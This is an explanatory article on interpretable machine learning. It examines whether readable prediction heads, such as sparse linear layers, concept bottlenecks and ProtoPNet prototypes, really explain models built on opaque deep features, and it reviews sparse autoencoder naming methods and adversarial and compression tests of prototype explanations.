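# Transparent prediction heads on opaque learned features

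## The readable head, the deep feature extractor and the claim that opacity only moves

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a prediction through a long series of numerical steps. The details of those steps come from training on examples, not from a programmer. The intermediate numbers have no labels, so an engineer can print them all and still not know why the network classified a photograph as a sparrow. This is why such networks are commonly called black boxes. Researchers can leave the network as it is and explain its behaviour afterwards (post-hoc explanation), or they can build a model whose workings a person can follow from the start.

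People have long known how to build readable models for tables of data with meaningful columns. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces a scoring system for the risk of re-arrest that adds or subtracts one point for each of five facts about a person's age and prior arrests. A judge could calculate the score on paper. Photographs have no such columns. A single pixel means nothing, so a rule that uses six pixels is no easier to understand than one that uses six thousand. Designers of readable models for images and text therefore usually have a deep network produce features and put the readable part on top.

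### A model in two parts

In symbols, such a model is a composition of two functions:

prediction = h(g(x))

Here x is the raw input. The function g is the deep network, called the feature extractor or backbone, which outputs a list of numbers called the feature vector. The function h is the head, the final part that turns the feature vector into a prediction. Feature vectors lie in the latent space. Distances in this space depend on whatever helped the network during training, so two photographs can be close there but look quite different to a person.

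Here, a hybrid model has a readable prediction head h on top of a deep feature extractor g that nobody has interpreted. Usage varies, and the review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) reserves "interpretable hybrid model" for models whose intermediate features people can understand, which is the property in dispute.

The heads come in several kinds. The simplest is a sparse linear layer, a weighted sum over a small selection of the backbone's features. A prototype head, as in the image classifier ProtoPNet, compares pieces of the input with prototypes, which are stored pieces of training images, and adds up the similarities. An additive head sums separate contributions, one for each input variable or each small patch of an image. A concept bottleneck model predicts scores for named properties, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the label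 from those scores. Some methods add a layer of named scores to an existing trained vision network without changing the network. A head can also be a logical rule, for example that two digits in a pair of images must add up to a given sum. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has a layer of concepts just before its output.

The two parts need not come from the same training run. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, describes the common practice of taking the lower part of an existing network as the backbone and adding a linear layer that maps its features to concepts. When the designer trains both parts, *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) lists three options: training the backbone first and then the head on its outputs, training the two independently, or training both at once. Joint training backpropagates the head's errors into g and changes the features.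 This pushes the backbone to encode in the scores whatever helps the final prediction, whether or not the scores are meant to represent it.

### The identity-head argument

According to the charge of relocated opacity, replacing the unreadable end of a network with a readable head leaves as much of the path from input to prediction unexplained as before, and only moves the unexplained part into the feature extractor.

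The simplest argument that opacity only moves starts with any black box F. Let the feature extractor g be F, and let the head h be the identity function, h(z) = z. Then h(g(x)) = F(x) for every x. The head is as readable as possible, but F is as opaque as before. So a readable head does not by itself limit how much g leaves unexplained.

No one would call an identity head an advance in transparency, but a more realistic head can do almost the same thing. If a backbone does the entire classification internally and outputs one number per class, a sparse linear head has little to do except copy those numbers. The head's formula would look much the same if the features were meaningful.

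De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove a theorem that supports the same conclusion. In their model, each named variable is a weighted sum of the variables that cause it. The score for shortness of breath, for instance, is a weighted sum of the scores for bronchitis and other lung disease. A neural network computes new weights for every input. The theorem states that such a model can approximate any function a deep network can, whatever the causal diagram looks like. If a variable has one cause with value v, its own value is w(x)·v, and since a deep network computes w(x), the product can take whatever value the task requires. If the variable has several causes, the network can set all the weights but one to zero. De Felice and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the linear form does not reduce accuracy. The theorem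 also shows how little a linear formula restricts a model when a deep network supplies its weights.

The identity-head argument is limited because it considers h in isolation. A designer can also constrain g, for example by training its outputs against human labels or by letting each feature depend on only a small region of the image. Whether such constraints leave less unexplained in a given model is an empirical question, so the claim that opacity only moves has to be shown case by case.

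### Readable formulas, unreadable inputs

The worry predates most of the models it now applies to. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described several things people might mean by a transparent model. One is simulatability, which means that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Another is decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree passes if it corresponds to a plain description such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton concluded that the inputs must themselves be individually interpretable, "disqualifying some models with highly engineered or anonymous features". The inputs to a hybrid model's head are anonymous features in this sense, unless something else in the design gives them a meaning.

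Lipton did not consider linear models automatically interpretable either. A linear model with enough terms can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A short formula with meaningful inputs helps, but readers can still misinterpret its weights. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

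*Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem with the inputs semantic opacity. A model is semantically opaque to a particular user if its decisions rest on features that have no interpretable meaning for that user. A feature that means something to a radiologist may mean nothing to the patient. The paper distinguishes this from structural opacity, the difficulty of understanding a model's mathematical machinery, and holds that either can occur without the other. In its example, an engineer wants to predict equipment failure from temperature readings. One model multiplies its internal state by a fixed matrix at each time step. This machinery is simple and may even respect known physical constraints, but the numbers in the state correspond to nothing the engineer thinks about. Another model has separate variables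 for temperature, thermal stress and wear, and connects them through a dense neural network. The engineer can inspect every value but still cannot tell how one affected another.

Hybrid models in general risk having the same fault as the matrix model, and there may be no name available for a learned feature. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) argues that a researcher may learn which features of the world a model tracks, and what each unit contributes to tracking them, and still find that the features look "inscrutable or gerrymandered".

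### Four questions for any hybrid model

Many heads expose concept scores, numbers that are supposed to indicate how strongly a named, human-understandable property is present. For such a model the general charge breaks down into four questions that have separate answers:

1. Does the prediction depend only on the exposed scores?
2. Does each score track what its name says?
3. Does it carry only that?
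4. Does the backbone compute it from the evidence a person would inspect?

Where a head has prototypes in place of named concepts, the picture that accompanies the prototype does the job of the name.

A prediction depends only on the exposed scores if any two inputs with the same scores receive the same prediction. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls this conditional interpretability and writes it as I(Y; X_j | C₁, …, C_K) = 0, meaning that once the concepts C₁ to C_K are known, no other input variable X_j adds information about the output Y. A bypass is a route by which other information reaches the prediction, and a model can have one even when its formula is easy to read. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an apple detector whose output is a straight-line function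 of one concept, with one line for red apples and another for green. Both lines are readable, but colour, which is not among the concepts, determines which one applies. The input-dependent weights in the causal model described earlier open a similar route.

For a score to match its name, the 2026 paper requires it to move in the right direction when the named property changes. If a person judges that an enlarged apple has become bigger, the model's "size" score must rise, by any amount. Barbiero and colleagues tested this idea with redness, which is about as easy as a concept gets. They checked whether three vision-language models, which other researchers use to label images with concepts automatically, correctly ranked copies of a handwritten digit in ever stronger shades of red. The rankings differed from one another in most cases and departed significantly from the true order, and the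 answers from two of the models could change when the same two images swapped places.

Correct predictions do not rule out such failures. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* gives the example of a model that decides whether a digit is even from two scores, named "zero" and "one". Suppose the names are swapped, so that a picture of 0 raises the score "one", and the head treats "one" as even. The head then gets parity right every time using only these scores, even though both names are wrong.

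Leakage is extra information in a concept score, beyond the concept the score is named for. Unlike in a bypass, this information passes through the exposed score. Lockhart (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, traces leakage to soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1. A yes-or-no score for a wing can carry at most one bit, but a soft score can carry more through differences such as that between 0.81 and 0.87, and the model may learn to use these to encode something unrelated to wings. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which concept scores encoded more than the concepts, and warns that this makes interpretations of the head unreliable.

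Grounding means that the backbone computes a score from the evidence a person would inspect to judge it. This is a stricter requirement than accuracy. If birds with a certain beak always appear against reeds, a "beak" score that depends on reeds can be right on every test photograph. A feature's receptive field, the region of the input that can affect it, limits what the feature can depend on. A feature can depend on reeds elsewhere in the picture if its receptive field covers the whole image, but not if it covers only one small patch.

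Researchers often test concept scores by intervention, setting a score by hand and observing the effect on the prediction. A user may do this to correct a mistaken score or to measure how much the concept matters. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which gave the design its current name, notes that the experiment concerns the model and not the world. Setting "wing colour" to black changes the model's output but not the bird. An intervention also overwrites the backbone's output, so it tests h but doesn't show how g computed the original score.

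### A duck on a pond

An invented example shows how much the four answers can differ. A model sorts photographs into mallards, gulls and pigeons. It shows users a single score, "webbed feet", and its prediction head labels the bird a mallard if the score is above 0.75, a gull if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and a pigeon if it is below 0.5. Unknown to users, the backbone computes the score by starting at 0.1, adding 0.5 if the photograph contains water and another 0.3 if the bird has a green head. A mallard on a pond scores 0.9, a gull over the sea 0.6 and a pigeon in the street 0.1. The model is always right on photographs like these.

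The prediction depends only on the exposed score, so there is no bypass, but the score has three other problems. It does not track webbed feet, since a mallard asleep on a lawn with its feet in full view scores 0.4 and the model labels it a pigeon. It also leaks information about head colour, which makes the scores of mallards and gulls differ by 0.3 although both have webbed feet, and the prediction head depends on this leakage to tell the two birds apart. Finally, the score of the mallard on the pond cannot be grounded in its feet, because they are under water and not visible.

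An ornithologist who sees that the gull has a score of 0.6 for webbed feet might raise it to 1, since gulls have webbed feet. The model then changes its correct answer, "gull", to "mallard". An attentive user might already have wondered why more webbing should make a gull into a mallard, but such oddities are much harder to notice with two hundred classes and a hundred scores.

### What half an explanation is worth

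A hybrid model explains how its feature scores produce its output. For example, "It is a mallard because the webbed-feet score is 0.9" is a true and complete account of that step, but it doesn't explain how the model got the score from the photograph.

Many researchers think, with good reason, that a readable head is worth having even on opaque features, partly because the alternative, post-hoc explanation, is poor. Rudin points out that an explanation that matches a black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot know which cases those are. Heat maps of the image regions a network responds to can look nearly identical for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". With a prototype head, by contrast, the similarities and weights the user sees are "the actual computations of the model". Rudin also describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained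 ones, and on that view a model can be an improvement without being fully transparent. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), which describes an early prototype network, explicitly leaves feature learning flexible and adds the prototype layer "for decision interpretation".

Another gain comes from splitting a hard classification into smaller subtasks, which Lockhart argues adds transparency to the process. A person can check a claim about a bird's wing more easily than a claim about its species. Barbiero and colleagues measure the gain by the number of cases to verify. A complete table of a model's behaviour on images of ten by ten black-or-white pixels would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰. If the prediction depends only on ten yes-or-no concepts, the table for the head has 1,024 rows, which a person could read. Their theorem about this reduction requires that the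 names of the concepts be sound translations of what the scores mean. Their survey of existing methods in *The Standard Interpretable Model* finds broad agreement on how to make predictions depend only on concepts by construction, but no method that guarantees by construction what the concepts mean. Designers instead assume the meaning, encourage it in training, or repair it afterwards.

The defence can also appeal to how people explain themselves. Lipton observed that humans have none of the forms of transparency that researchers ask of models. Hospitals accept a radiologist's report of a tumour based on a mass with an irregular edge, even though the radiologist cannot say how the visual cortex found the edge. It therefore seems harsh to demand more of a classifier than an explanation based on its findings.

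The comparison is fair, but it depends on the radiologist's colleagues being able to check the report. They can look at the place it mentions on the same scan and see whether there is an irregular edge, and they mean the same thing by the words. Nobody can check the mallard on the pond this way, because its feet aren't visible. The value of the readable head therefore depends on what its scores are based on, which can't be determined from h.

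## A sparse linear layer on ordinary deep features

The smallest step from a black box to a hybrid model keeps the backbone unchanged. Most image classifiers already end in a linear layer, with one weighted sum per class, but the layer is too large to read. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, this layer takes 2,048 features. It therefore has about two million weights on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the trained backbone and refitted only the last layer, so that each class would use few features. They wanted to help engineers find unexpected faults in a model, without explaining all of it.

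### Fitting a short list of features

They used the elastic net, a standard method from statistics. For a numerical target, it looks for the weights β and the constant β₀ that minimise

(1/2N) · ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ · [ ½(1 − α) · ‖β‖₂² + α · ‖β‖₁ ]

X has a row for each of the N training examples and a column for each feature, all on a common scale, and y holds the correct outputs. The first term measures the error. The bracketed term penalizes the weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Lowering a weight from 0.01 to 0 reduces this sum as much as lowering another from 1.01 to 1, so a feature that reduces the error too little gets a weight of exactly zero. The sum of squares, ‖β‖₂², is almost zero for small weights, so it rarely removes a feature, but it lets closely correlated features enter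 the layer together. For classification, a classification loss replaces the squared error.

Each value of λ gives a different layer. Wong and colleagues fitted 100 of them, starting with a λ just large enough to make every weight zero and lowering it step by step to a thousandth of that value. This sequence, called the regularisation path, runs from an empty layer towards a dense one. To choose one layer, they held back a tenth of the training images and took the sparsest layer whose accuracy on these images was at most 5% below the best. The threshold is subjective, and a user who cares more about accuracy can pick a denser layer from the same path.

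On ImageNet, the sparse layer kept about 20 of 2,048 features per class, and accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. Accuracy fell further on a dataset of ten scene types, from 83.3% to 77.4%. Classifiers of toxic comments needed fewer than ten features per class, and the insult classifier improved.

Looking only at the original layer's largest weights gives a misleading picture, although it would be easier than fitting a sparse layer. When Wong and colleagues restricted the original ImageNet layer to the ten heaviest features of each class, its accuracy was 58.46%, and it still reached 55.22% without those ten. The sparse layer reached 69.78% with its top ten and only 10.84% without them. The original layer's largest weights were even more misleading in a classifier of film reviews built on the language model BERT. Its five heaviest features scored 53.10%, little better than chance, while all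 the others together scored 91.28%.

### Describing the features that remain

The prediction depends on the image only through the sparse head, and a reader could recompute the sum for one class by hand. But the features have no names, so the reader sees only entries such as "feature 812, weight 0.3". The receptive field doesn't help identify a feature either, because ResNet-50 averages each feature over the whole photograph.

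Wong and colleagues described the features with two existing tools. Feature visualisation adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until it activates a feature as strongly as possible. LIME, a method for explaining black boxes, takes a real photograph that strongly activates the feature, fits a simple linear model to find which patches matter, and highlights them. For text, they averaged LIME's weights for each word over many sentences and displayed the highest-scoring words as a word cloud. In the sparse layer's features for the class "quill", these tools showed a feathery texture and a glass bottle in the background.

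These descriptions are post-hoc explanations, so interpreting each term in the readable sum depends on the kind of evidence that Rudin distrusts. LIME approximates the feature near one photograph, and the approximation may fail elsewhere. A visualisation shows what pushes a feature to its extreme, which may differ from what produces the moderate values in most photographs. Wong and colleagues also admit that visualisations of ordinary image networks are "often hard to parse". Their main examples come from a network with adversarial training, in which it learns from images altered to fool it. Its features look more natural to people, but it is less accurate, at 61.23% even before the refitting.

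### What people learned from the sparse layers

Wong and colleagues tested whether the descriptions helped people predict the model's output. Crowdworkers saw visualisations of five features that a layer uses for an undisclosed class, along with their weights. They then guessed which of three photographs the model gave the highest probability for that class. Each layer had 1,000 tasks, with five workers per task. The workers' joint answer was right 63.02% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.61% with the original layer, which is close to the 33.33% expected from guessing. The gap remained when the correct photograph showed an object from another class (57.33% against 30.64%), so the workers were doing more than recognising the object.

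This is good evidence that sparsity helps, but it comes from the adversarially trained network. The sparse layer in this study had 39 features per class and an accuracy of 57.65%. Wong and colleagues did not run the test on the layer with 20 features and 72% accuracy, whose features are harder to picture.

Wong and colleagues also used sparse layers to look for biases. Toxic-BERT, a classifier of online comments, was known to treat mentions of social groups as a sign of toxicity. In its sparse version, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for features that count towards toxicity. They made up only 7.5% of the clouds for the ten heaviest features of the original layer, where a reader could easily miss them. A later model, Debiased-BERT, was supposed to be free of this bias. Its sparse layer suggested that the bias had changed direction, since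 identity words made up 43% of the clouds for features that count against toxicity. Wong and colleagues then added the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the model had caught. This changed the verdict to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases with the sparse layer and 62.2% with the original dense layer. The word clouds alone could have been misleading, but this test on actual sentences confirmed the bias in both the sparse and original models.

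For images, crowdworkers looked at photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, described any pattern the photographs shared, and judged whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They found a pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. Some were shortcuts, such as water for "snorkel" and chain-link fences for "ballplayer". In the examples Wong and colleagues show, adding water or a fence to an unrelated photograph produced the wrong label.

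Setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse ImageNet layer's errors, or 26% in the adversarially trained network. Crowdworkers were shown photographs from the latter network whose errors could be corrected this way, without any labels. They said the visualised pattern of the responsible feature was present in 70.70% of the photographs, compared with 16.63% for a randomly chosen feature. An engineer can therefore often tell which feature caused an error and what it resembles, but not why the backbone activated it.

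### Directions in place of single features

In all these studies, a person had to work out what each feature meant by looking at pictures or words. Often a feature has no single meaning, because one feature of a deep network can respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more properties than it has features by giving each property its own direction in the latent space, so every feature helps represent many properties.

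A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It turns a feature vector a into a longer list of non-negative activations z₁, …, z_m and uses them to rebuild the vector:

z = max(0, W·a),  â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Training chooses the matrix W and the directions d₁, …, d_m to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The penalty is a sum of absolute values, like the one in the elastic net, but it limits how many directions the SAE uses for each image rather than how many features each class uses. Training requires no labels, and the resulting directions are unnamed.

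Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) applied this technique to CLIP in *Discover-then-Name*. CLIP is a pair of networks that place images and texts in a shared latent space, with a photograph close to a fitting caption. They trained an SAE with 8,192 directions on CLIP's features for a large set of web images. They then named each direction after the word with the closest CLIP vector, choosing from the 20,000 most frequent English words. Finally, they fitted a sparse linear head to the SAE's activations for each of four classification tasks, using the same named directions throughout. On ImageNet, the sparse head was 72.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for an ordinary linear layer on the same CLIP features.

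That accuracy is not evidence that the names are correct, because Rao and colleagues attached them to scores that already existed. A different word list would change the explanations without changing any predictions. When they removed "bridge" from the list, two directions were renamed "prague" and "lisbon". When they added more specific terms, the same two were renamed "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". The procedure also gives every direction a word, even if none fits.

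To check the names, Rao and colleagues asked 22 people to rate 15 SAE directions and 9 of CLIP's original features. For each one, participants saw the twelve photographs that activated it most, along with a word, and rated whether the photographs had something in common and whether the word described it. The SAE directions did clearly better on both counts, but those whose closest word was still far away often had no recognisable theme. The study was small and tested only the strongest activations. A second check used photographs with human labels for 102 attributes. The named directions agreed with these labels less well than CLIP did when it compared the photographs with the attribute names directly (18.3 against 22.0 on an overlap scale from 0 to 100).

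Another experiment, meant to show that users can repair such a model, also bears on grounding. In the training photographs, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. Rao and colleagues fitted a head with five concepts per class, then deleted those that did not name birds, such as "forest" and "beach", leaving "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks". Accuracy on test photographs with all combinations of bird and background rose from 82.8% to 89.4%. But the model recognised 91.4% of water birds on water and only 71.3% of those on land. Since the head's only remaining inputs were the scores for these bird concepts, the background probably affects those scores. Rao and colleagues note a similar case, in which a direction named "plane" is active for a photograph of an airport terminal.

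### Names that shape the scores

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, treat a generated name as "only a hypothesis" about what a direction does. They therefore do not feed the SAE's activations to the head. Their method has more steps, and it works with any image backbone:

1. Train an SAE on the backbone's features and discard directions that are almost never active.
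2. For each remaining direction, show GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, ten photographs that activate it strongly and ten that do not activate it. Ask for a short description, and merge descriptions that are nearly identical.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark the named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 photographs.
4. Train a new concept layer on the frozen backbone to predict these marks, then fit a sparse linear head with the solver that Wong and colleagues wrote.

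The scores that reach the head are predictions of GPT-4.1's labels, and the SAE is used only to suggest concepts and select photographs. To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues hold the length of explanations constant by tuning each head until an average of five concepts account for 95% of the total contributions to a class. The table gives the accuracies under this limit for bird species, skin lesions and ImageNet.

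| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original black box | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| Discover-then-Name, larger CLIP backbone | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |
| Discover-then-Name, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.21% | 35.38% | 46.71% |

With this limit, *Discover-then-Name* does much worse than the 72.9% accuracy that Rao and colleagues reported for ImageNet without it. They had found that short explanations reduced accuracy only slightly, but they counted concepts differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. At least by the stricter count, the high accuracy depended on many small contributions that no user would read.

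In this design, the names affect the predictions. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 72.18% to 56.76%. The open model gave more generic descriptions, so more of them merged, and the number of concepts fell from 2,648 to 1,768. GPT-4.1 also made mistakes. Some concepts for moles refer to skin tone, probably because it over-interpreted the highlighting that marked the active region in the photographs.

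The evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named after is weaker than the evidence for the model's accuracy. On ImageNet, a concept score ranks a photograph with the concept above one without it 88.9% of the time, but GPT-4.1 also supplied the labels for this test. De Santis and colleagues say that a high result shows only that the labels are consistent and learnable. To compare GPT-4.1 with human labellers, they had it label attributes in a set of bird photographs that people had already labelled. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 69.46% of the time when it saw 25 photographs in a grid, as in the method itself, and 74% when it saw one at a time. The human labels are noisy, so the true error rate is uncertain. Labelling ImageNet one photograph at a time would have cost about $9,250 instead of $370, though this difference should shrink as models get cheaper.

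### Whether naming removes the opacity

Naming a feature is more useful than calling it "feature 812", because someone can test whether the name is right. But De Santis and colleagues concede that "the concept prediction remains a black-box", and that heads trained on random words in place of real concepts still do far better than chance. Their method also uses another opaque system, GPT-4.1, to choose the concepts and label which photographs show them, though GPT-4.1 plays no part in the finished model's predictions. *Discover-then-Name* likewise relies on CLIP's text network to choose the words.

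The directions may also be less meaningful than their names suggest. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial feature vectors out of 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version of the test, three of the four SAE designs found only 7–9% of these directions, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. On a real language model, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parameters stayed at or near their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 on an automatic test of how well descriptions fit the activations, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The researchers did not test image models, but the result is a warning for this whole approach, because a direction can have a description that fits its activations without being a unit that the backbone uses.

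Later work mostly tries to name concepts more carefully. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) has a multimodal model summarise the images with the highest scores. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which concerns text classifiers, warns that generated names can sound plausible when the evidence is weak. It checks each name against examples and separately tests whether the head uses the concept. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) first reduces the number of concepts, on most of its image datasets to between a sixteenth and a sixtieth of the SAE's active directions. This makes it practical for an automated agent to test each name on new or edited images, for instance to find out whether a concept follows colour or shape. That is a much better test than looking up the nearest word. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to review the few dozen names that remain, partly because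 a well-named concept can be a shortcut that the model should not rely on. They list verifying the agent's names as an open problem.

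## ProtoPNet and classification by comparison with training images

A prototype network ties every feature its prediction head uses to a piece of a training photograph, so people don't have to describe anonymous features afterwards. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) presented the best-known design, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). They compare it to a person who identifies a clay-coloured sparrow by pointing out that its head and wing bars look like those of a typical one.

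### One photograph through the network

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They cropped each photograph to the bird and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels. The backbone is a convolutional network such as ResNet-34 or VGG-19, already trained on ImageNet, with two small extra layers. It outputs a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each containing 128, 256 or 512 numbers. ProtoPNet does not average these 49 vectors, so each one still corresponds to a location in the photograph.

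The prediction head stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in total. Each prototype p_j is a vector of the same length as the patch vectors. For a new photograph with patch vectors z, the calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the squared distance ‖z − p_j‖² between every patch vector and every prototype.
2. Convert each distance into a similarity, s(z, p_j) = log[(‖z − p_j‖² + 1) / (‖z − p_j‖² + ε)], where ε is a tiny constant.
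3. For each prototype, keep only the highest similarity anywhere in the photograph: a_j = max_z s(z, p_j).
4. For each class k, add up these similarities, multiplied by the weights for that class: score_k = Σ_j w_kj · a_j.

A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The logarithm makes similarity much higher for very close matches. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match has a similarity of 9.21, while a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69.

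In one published example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 with a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 with a prototype of its wing. The user sees each prototype next to the matching part of the photograph, along with the similarity and the weight. To draw these pictures, the software stretches the 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and puts a box around the top 5% of values.

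### Two species and four prototypes

Suppose a model knows only mallards and gulls, has two prototypes for each, and describes a patch with two numbers instead of 128 or more. A new photograph has three patches. Patch A, on the bird's head, has the vector (0.8, 0.8). Patch B, on the wing, has (0.2, 0.7), and patch C, in the background, has (0.5, 0.5). With ε = 0.0001, the first three steps give these results:

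| Prototype | Vector | Closest patch | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard head | (0.9, 0.8) | A | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Mallard wing | (0.2, 0.9) | B | 0.04 | 3.26 |
| Gull head | (0.9, 0.2) | C | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Gull wing | (0.1, 0.3) | B | 0.17 | 1.93 |

If every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the mallard score is 4.61 + 3.26 = 7.87 and the gull score is 1.61 + 1.93 = 3.54. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of about 99% for "mallard". Anyone can check this arithmetic. It doesn't use the words "head" and "wing" in the table, or the pictures.

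### Training the prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the backbone and the prototypes change together while the weights stay fixed, at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. The quantity to minimise is

classification error + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

where, for n training photographs x_i with labels y_i,

Clst = (1/n) Σ_i min ‖z − p_j‖², over patches z of x_i and prototypes p_j of class y_i

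Sep = −(1/n) Σ_i min ‖z − p_j‖², over patches z of x_i and prototypes p_j of all other classes

Lowering the clustering cost, Clst, gives each photograph at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. Lowering the separation cost, Sep, moves the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species. The mallard photograph above would contribute 0.01 to the clustering cost and −0.17 to the separation cost. Both costs use only the species labels, so nobody has to mark heads or wings in the photographs.

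After this stage the prototypes are arbitrary points in latent space. The second stage, projection, replaces each one with the nearest patch vector from the training photographs of its class, so the software can show the real patch that each prototype corresponds to. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class has a large enough lead. The required lead is 2m · log[(1 + δ)(2 − δ)], where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, reflects how far they may move. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is about 14 or more, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

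The last stage refits the weights and penalizes the absolute values of those that connect a prototype to classes other than its own. Most of these weights shrink to nearly zero, which removes arguments of the form "it is a gull because it does not look like a mallard".

The constraint reduces accuracy only slightly. With six backbones, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%. It was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of an ordinary network with the same backbone, and it was higher with two of the six. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8% but made the list of prototypes longer.

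### Rudin's case for prototype networks

Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's authors, values prototype heads because they show the comparison the model computes. The similarities and weights in the explanation therefore cannot differ from those used in the prediction.

Chen and colleagues also compare ProtoPNet with attention models, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most for the prediction. An attention model may highlight a wing without explaining why it chose the wing. ProtoPNet explains the choice by showing a training patch that the region resembles. It also needs no separate network to produce pictures of its prototypes. An earlier prototype network by some of the same researchers used a decoder to turn prototypes back into images, but the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures from natural photographs.

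All this is correct for the prediction head, because a photograph can affect the label only through the 2,000 similarities. But the explanation "this looks like that" also depends on an inference that is not in the formula. Chen and colleagues infer from a small distance in latent space that the photograph has a patch with "a similar concept" to the prototype's. The clustering and separation costs encourage this but do not guarantee it, because they reward any pattern that separates the species, visible or not. As evidence, the paper shows the nearest patches for three prototypes, which are heads of black-footed albatrosses, yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers and feet of a gull. It reports that this agreement holds generally, except for prototypes that mostly match background, which can be pruned automatically.

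### Close in latent space, different to the eye

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) write in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that, for its explanations to make sense, ProtoPNet should give two patches a high similarity exactly when people find them similar. They trained ProtoPNets with three backbones on the bird photographs and found both high similarity between patches that look different to people and low similarity between patches that look alike.

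Hoffmann and colleagues produced high similarity scores between patches that look nothing alike. They started with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the bird's head. They then searched for a change to the pixels, of at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels, that would lower the similarity at that place and raise it somewhere else. People could not see the change, and in the published examples the model still classified the bird correctly. But the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity than before. On 200 photographs, they tried to move the match for each of the five best-matching prototypes to an arbitrary place. They succeeded with at least one prototype in 99.5% of photographs for ResNet-18 and 93.0% for ResNet-34.

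Adversarial training is the obvious fix. It reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Few people would accept that loss of accuracy, and the explanations could still go wrong in about a third of cases.

All ordinary neural networks are vulnerable to crafted noise, which does not occur in ordinary bird photographs, and Hoffmann and colleagues concede that the result is not very surprising. Their other experiment is harder to dismiss because it needs no attacker. They randomly picked 100 of the 200 species and compressed the photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality, which left barely visible artefacts. A similar difference between classes could arise by accident if a hospital merged scans from two machines and most of the sick patients came from one of them.

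The models learned to use the artefacts. Accuracy was between 80% and 82% when the test photographs had the same compression as the training photographs, but between 45% and 50% on the original, uncompressed test photographs. Without the artefacts, the similarity to the best-matching prototype often dropped sharply, and other prototypes ranked highest. Yet the explanations for the compressed photographs looked reasonable, with a bird's wing or head next to a similar wing or head, and a user would have concluded that the model compared plumage. The similarity score leaks information about the file format, in the sense used for concept scores, and the picture that labels the score does not show this.

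The repair works better here. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training image with a probability of 50%, regardless of species, accuracy was between 74% and 78% on both kinds of test photographs, and the similarities became much steadier, though not completely stable. But this only helps against an artefact that the designer already suspects, and the explanations would not have revealed this one because they looked fine.

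### The box and the evidence

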